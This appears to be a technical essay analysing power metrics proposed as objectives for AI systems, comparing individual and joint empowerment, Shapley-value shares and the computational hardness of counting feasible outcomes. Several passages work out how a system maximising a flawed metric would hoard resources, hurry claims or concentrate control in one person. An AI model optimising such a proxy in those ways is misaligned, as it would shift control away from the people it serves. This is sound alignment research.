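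The main weakness of dividing by the number of people who could take something is that it ignores who would want it. Suppose the prize is a violin and only one of the ten people plays. Division gives the violinist a tenth of a violin, although nobody else would compete for it. If the other nine moved away, the violinist's share would rise to a whole violin, even though the violinist could do nothing new. Equal division matches people's real chances only when everybody is certain to want the good, as with a single boat in a flood. If each of the ten wants the prize 2% of the time, somebody who wants it gets it about nine times in ten, but division still gives them a tenth.

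The obvious improvement is to divide by the number of people who are likely to want the good. Soukhov and colleagues' discount for travel time does part of this, as it counts only about 13,650 of town A's 50,000 people as seeking work across the three centres. But wants are harder to measure than travel time, and a system that divided goods by demand would have to estimate them, which maximising human power was meant to avoid. Averaging over all possible goals, as Heitzig and Potham do, avoids estimating anyone's actual goal, but it treats the nine other people as the violinist's rivals, each as likely to want the violin as to have any other goal on the list.

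### How a claim changes each total

The corrections differ most in how they respond when somebody claims a good for good. Suppose all ten villagers want the plot for one of its 16 uses, and one of them then claims it:

| | Plot free | After the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of guaranteed options, in bits | 0 | 4 |
| Sum of I with ζ = 2, in bits | 2.4 | 4 |
| Total POWER in equilibrium, in rewards | 1 | 1 |
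| Divided options, in uses of the plot | 16 | 16 |
| Joint power, in bits | 7.3 | 4 |

(The second row still averages over all 17 goals, as Heitzig and Potham's metric would, because the robot does not know what the villagers want.)

A system that maximises the sum of reachable options would keep the plot unclaimed for as long as it could. The first two corrections reverse this incentive, so a system using either would favour anyone claiming the plot as soon as possible. The next two give it no incentive either way. Using I in P instead of a plain sum brings back a slight preference for keeping the plot free. The score falls from −3.08 to −3.18 when someone claims the plot, because the claim leaves nine people with no chance of getting it.

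Joint power falls by 3.3 bits, nearly all of it from losing the choice of who gets the plot. The ten villagers hold that choice jointly, so it does not appear in any one villager's figure, even after correction.

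## Corrections based on what the group can do together

A system meant to value choices that people can only make together, such as who gets the village plot, has to directly measure which outcomes the group can bring about (the joint feasible set).

### Two worlds with the same individual figures

Suppose Ann and Bob each have their own prize, which arrives with probability 0.75 and which they may turn down. The two prizes arrive independently. In a second case, they share a single prize that is always available. Each wants it half the time, and a fair draw decides who gets it if both claim it, so a person who claims it gets it with probability 0.75.

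In both worlds, Ann's goal-attainment capability is 0.75 for having a prize and 1 for going without. With no discount and ζ = 2, her individual power is log₂(1 + 0.75²), or 0.64 bits. Bob's figures are the same, and P is −0.36 in both worlds. But the worlds differ in what can happen:

| | Separate prizes | One contested prize |
|---|---|---|
| Both want a prize and both get one | 56% | 0% |
| Both want a prize and exactly one gets it | 38% | 100% |
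| Both want a prize and neither gets it | 6% | 0% |
| Only one wants a prize and gets it | 75% | 100% |

A formula that uses only Ann's 0.64 and Bob's 0.64 must give the two worlds the same score. Heitzig and Potham rule out any other input with their axiom P0, Individualism. More detail about each person would not help, because each person's full list of capabilities is the same in both worlds.

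The other individual measures fail in the same way. Measuring reachable options does not distinguish two people who each have a lamp from two people who share the staircase lamp. Measuring guaranteed options does not distinguish the staircase lamp from the single prize. Joint power differs in both comparisons.

There is some reason to treat the two worlds alike. If Ann and Bob each want a prize half the time, independently, each has the same chances in both worlds, and together they receive 0.75 prizes on average. The difference matters when they want prizes at the same time. If the prizes are boats and both people want one in a flood, separate boats carry 1.5 people on average, while a contested boat carries one.

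P0 also has a practical advantage. The aggregate in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper also depends only on individual powers, and its central part is a sum over people, which a system can estimate from a random sample. Changing how the individual figures combine does not remove the limitation. An appendix to the 2026 paper describes a version that combines each person's power over time before combining people, and Yang and colleagues mention an objective that adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's with an adjustable weight. Both would still give the two worlds equal scores.

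The problem remains if each person's goals describe the whole world, so that "Ann and Bob both have a prize" is one of Ann's goals. The 2026 paper suggests using every possible state as a goal, though not to solve this problem. Suppose the goals are the possible final states, and the separate prizes now always arrive. There are four final states, and Ann can attain each with probability ½, because Bob's half of the state depends on him. She therefore has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. In the contested world there are three final states, which she can attain with probabilities 5/6, 1/3 and 2/3, so she has 0.32 bits. The system would then prefer one contested prize to two certain ones, because the second prize adds goals that Ann does not control.

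### Joint power and who chooses

Scoring each situation by joint power makes the overcount zero by definition, but joint power does not depend on who chooses. Suppose Ann controls the prize and can keep it, give it to Bob or lock it away. The same three profiles are possible as when both can reach for it, so joint power is still 1.58 bits. With ten people, it is 3.46 bits whether they all have access to the prize or one of them controls it.

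Capdepuy and colleagues model agents acting on a shared environment. They use the same diagram for two agents as for a single agent with two actuators, such as a robot with two arms. In each case, the two actions affect the environment's next state, and the capacity measures only how much the actions together can determine about that state.

A system that maximises joint power could therefore concentrate control in one person. Suppose it can either give five residents a heater switch each, or install a panel that controls six bedrooms, including Ann's, and give Ann the only key. It would install the panel, because joint power is 6 bits for the panel and 5 for the switches. A system that maximises Heitzig and Potham's P would choose the switches. If it assumes that Ann sets the other five rooms without regard to what their occupants want, each of those occupants has −1 bit, and P is −3.86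 for the panel and −2.91 for the switches.

Whether an outside controller lowers joint power depends on how the modeller defines joint power. If the AI system keeps the key to the panel, all 64 combinations of warm and cold rooms can still occur, so counting profiles still gives 6 bits. The noisy form gives 0 bits, because nothing the residents do affects the result. A designer who wants to measure human power should use the noisy form, although it would not distinguish Ann's panel from six separate switches.

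### Dividing joint power among people

A natural correction is to divide the group's joint power among its members and apply an aggregate such as P to their shares. The shares add up to the joint power, so nothing is counted twice, and they can also show whether one person holds all of it.

We could add people one at a time and credit each with whatever they add. Ann alone can have the prize or not, which is 1 bit. Adding Bob raises the number of profiles from 2 to 3, so he adds 0.58 bits. A third person would add 0.42 and a tenth only 0.14. But the credit depends on the order. If Bob came first, he would get the 1 bit and Ann the 0.58. The chain rule for information has the same problem, since it splits the two-bulb lamp's 1.5 bits into 0.5 for whoever comes first and 1 for the other.

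The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. The Shapley value of a player in a cooperative game is the average of what that player adds, taken over every order in which the players could arrive. For the prize, Ann and Bob each get (1 + 0.58)/2, or 0.79 bits. Write v(S) for what a group S can do without the others. With n people in all, person i's share is

Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

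where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. If we let v(S) be the base-2 logarithm of the number of profiles the group can produce while everyone else does nothing, the shares for the earlier cases are:

| | Ann alone | Bob alone | Both | Ann's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
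| One prize, open to both | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Lamp with two switches | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Door with two keys | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ann hands out the prize | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

The last row shows that division reveals who chooses, and the door's row credits both people with control that neither has alone.

### What the absent people do

The function v needs an assumption about what people outside the group do. Suppose Ann wins the prize whenever both reach for it. If people outside the group do nothing, Ann and Bob can each choose alone whether to have the prize, so their shares are still 0.79 bits each and Ann's priority makes no difference. Suppose instead that people outside the group do their worst, and v counts what a group can guarantee for its own members. Ann alone can guarantee either having the prize or going without it, which is 1 bit, while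 Bob can guarantee only going without it, which is 0. Ann's share is then 1.29 bits and Bob's is 0.29. The second assumption describes the rule better, but the modeller must again decide which hostile acts to leave out.

When actions are noisy, and everyone acts independently with the same habits throughout, the Shapley shares are the same whether we treat absent people's actions as noise or as known and fixed, even though the two treatments gave very different sums earlier. With the two-bulb lamp, treating Bob as noise gives Ann 0.5 bits when she comes first and 1 bit when she comes second. Treating him as fixed swaps these values, so her average is 0.75 bits either way. The same holds for any number of people, because fixing the absent people's actions gives each person the contribution they would have made in the reverse order with those actions treated as noise.

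Shapley's value is only one way to divide the total. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) gives a share to the pair as well as to each member. If two random switches determine a result as they do for the staircase lamp, the pair gets the whole bit and the individuals get nothing. If two inputs are always identical and the result copies them, each gets half a bit and the pair gets nothing. A separate share for the pair seems to describe the staircase lamp more accurately, since neither switch alone gives any information about the light, but the aggregate P has no place for a pair. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek, 2022) studies wider families of divisions, including random-order values, which may give some orders of arrival more weight than others.

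Another candidate is the most even division that meets the constraints of the problem. *Fairness in Multiterminal Data Compression* (2018) compares it with the Shapley value for users who have to send overlapping data. In its three-user example, the Shapley value assigns 1.5, 0.3 and 0.3 bits, while the most even workable division assigns 1, 0.55 and 0.55. Each share in that problem is a burden, so evening out the shares relieves the user who has the most to send. But shares of power should describe what people have, so evening them out would hide the inequality that P is supposed to detect.

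In the house with ten residents, using Shapley shares in P gives sensible results. The spare room is worth 0.35 bits to each resident, so P is −2.98, slightly below the −2.91 for five heaters. P for Ann's panel is −3.17, because nine people have no share in it.

However, Ann's share of 0.79 bits does not correspond to anything she can do. It also depends on how many others could claim the prize, whether or not they want it. With 100 others, it would be 0.07 bits. So averaging over orders of arrival does not solve the violinist's problem.

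### A figure for every group

In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative to dividing one total. The system could define a collective power for every group of people, based on how well the group can attain collective goals, and let P depend on all of these figures.

This gives three figures for Ann and Bob instead of two. Suppose a collective goal is a profile and the pair cooperates to reach it. In the world with separate unreliable prizes, they can reach the profile where neither has a prize for certain, each of the two profiles where only one has a prize with probability 3/4, and the profile where both have one with probability 9/16. With ζ = 2, their collective power is log₂(1 + 0.5625 + 0.5625 + 0.3164), or 1.29 bits. In the contested world, they can reach each of the three feasible profiles for certain, so their collective power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

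The third figure distinguishes the worlds, but it ranks the contested prize higher. Because of the exponent, separate prizes would need to arrive about 86% of the time to match one guaranteed prize that the pair can allocate as they like. With ζ = 1, the separate prizes score slightly higher, at 1.61 bits. A designer who adds group figures to reward a second prize would therefore still have to check how heavily the measure penalizes unreliable prizes.

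The footnote does not say how to combine the groups' figures, and simply adding them would bring back the overcount. If ten people each control their own lamp, each person's bit is counted in 512 groups, so the total is 5,120 bits for ten lamps. The Shapley formula is one way to weight the groups so that the result adds up correctly.

The number of groups is also a problem. With n people there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups, which is 1,023 for ten people and about 1.07 billion for 30. Larger groups also have more combinations of goals. In the village with 16 uses for the plot, each of the ten villagers has 17 goals, so the whole village has 17¹⁰, or about two trillion, combinations, of which only 161 are feasible.

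Measuring only small groups would save most of the work, because thirty people form just 465 groups of one or two. But it can miss a shortage entirely. In the car park with 3 spaces and ten drivers, the limit affects only groups of four or more, so the figures for all 175 smaller groups are the same as they would be with unlimited space.

There is a safer way to reduce the calculation when people fall into separate circles that do not affect one another. A second 2018 paper on fairness in data compression, *Decomposition of Shapley Value*, shows how to calculate shares separately for each circle. In one of its examples, users 1 and 3 have one bit in common, and user 2's data are independent of theirs. User 1 also has one bit that nobody else has, and user 3 has 0.6. Each gets their own bits plus half of the common bit, so their shares are 1.5 and 1.1 bits. User 2 gets 1 bit. Thirty people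 in six isolated households of five would need only 6 × 31 = 186 group figures. Few real households are isolated, though, and the shared resources that cause the overcount are often what links them.

### How hard it is to count

Even a single figure for the whole group can be impractical to compute. Suppose each household in a village may drill a well, but some pairs of wells would draw on the same water, so only one of the two can work. If each household is a dot and a line joins any two that conflict, a feasible profile is a set of dots with no lines between them, which mathematicians call an independent set. Counting the feasible profiles means counting the graph's independent sets.

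Independent sets are easy to count for some patterns of conflict. If no wells conflict, there are 2ⁿ, and if they all conflict, there are n + 1, as with the single prize. On a street where only next-door neighbours conflict, we can count by looking at the last house. If it has no well, the other houses have the same options as a street one house shorter. If it has a well, its neighbour can't have one, and the remaining houses have the same options as a street two houses shorter. Each count is therefore the sum of the previous two, which gives 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 144 for ten houses. The joint power of ten houses is log₂ 144 ≈ 7.17 bits, while their individual powers add up to 10 bits.

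Nobody knows a fast method for counting independent sets when the pattern of conflicts is arbitrary. "Fast" here means that the time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In 1979 Leslie Valiant introduced the class #P (pronounced "sharp P") for problems that ask how many solutions there are, where a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. A problem in this class is #P-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Scott Provan and Michael Ball proved in 1983 that counting independent sets is #P-complete, even when the dots fall into two camps and every line runs from one camp to the other. Catherine Greenhill showed in 2000 that it is also #P-complete when nobody conflicts with more than three others.

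These theorems concern the worst case. A computer can check all of the roughly one billion combinations for 30 households, but 100 households have about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. An AI system would also have to repeat the count for each action it considers.

The number of feasible combinations can sometimes be approximated. Choosing combinations at random and checking how many are feasible works for a small village. But with 100 people and one prize, only 101 of the roughly 10³⁰ combinations are feasible, so the sample would almost certainly contain none. In 2006, Dror Weitz found a better method that approximates the count to any desired accuracy in reasonable time, if nobody conflicts with more than five others. Allan Sly proved in 2010 that no comparable method exists once people may conflict with six others, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

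Allowing an error of one bit does not make joint power easier to compute in general, even though joint power is a logarithm and one bit corresponds to a factor of two in the count. Suppose a fast method could always find joint power to within one bit. We could run it on 100 separate copies of the same village, whose joint power is exactly 100 times as large, and divide the answer by 100. The error would then be at most 0.01 bits.

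In practice, researchers use estimates without such guarantees. Van der Heiden and colleagues train a neural network to guess, from the next state of the world, which joint action the agents took. The better it guesses, the more the agents' actions must have determined that state, which gives a lower bound on joint empowerment. But this bound can be far too low, and a system that maximised it might prefer situations where joint control is easy for the network to recognise, even when people would have more of it elsewhere.

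### Combinations that people cannot arrange

Counting feasible profiles assumes that the group can coordinate to choose among them. For ten people and one prize, the 3.46 bits of joint power include the power to ensure that Ann gets it, which requires the other nine to hold back. If each person instead reaches for the prize independently with the same probability, and a fair draw decides among those who reach, their actions carry at most 2.84 bits of information about the result. This maximum occurs when each person reaches about one time in eight.

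Making up the difference requires communication. In Capdepuy and colleagues' model, a common source provides the coordination without using any of the environment's capacity. They point out that agents in a richer world would have to send coordinating signals through the environment, leaving less of its limited capacity for everything else they do.

Being able to talk may not be enough either. If Ann and Bob share the well from the earlier example, there are four combinations of pumping hard and pumping moderately, so joint power is 2 bits. But without an enforceable agreement, they will probably both pump hard. Counting only the combinations that self-interested people would settle on leaves one, or 0 bits. That is too low, because neighbours sometimes keep agreements nobody enforces. The right figure lies between 0 and 2 bits and depends on how much the two trust each other, which we can't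 tell from the list of feasible combinations.

This assumption also affects what a system would do. If the system could give Ann and Bob a telephone, they could toss a coin for the fragile prize instead of both grabbing it and breaking it. Three profiles are feasible with or without the telephone, so coordinated joint power is 1.58 bits either way, and a system maximising it would gain nothing by providing one. If we instead assume that people act independently until they can communicate, the telephone raises joint power from 1.5 to 1.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham's individual figures increase much more. If each person wants the prize half the time, the telephone raises the chance that a person who wants it will get it from 0.5 to 0.75, and individual power doubles from 0.32 to 0.64 bits.
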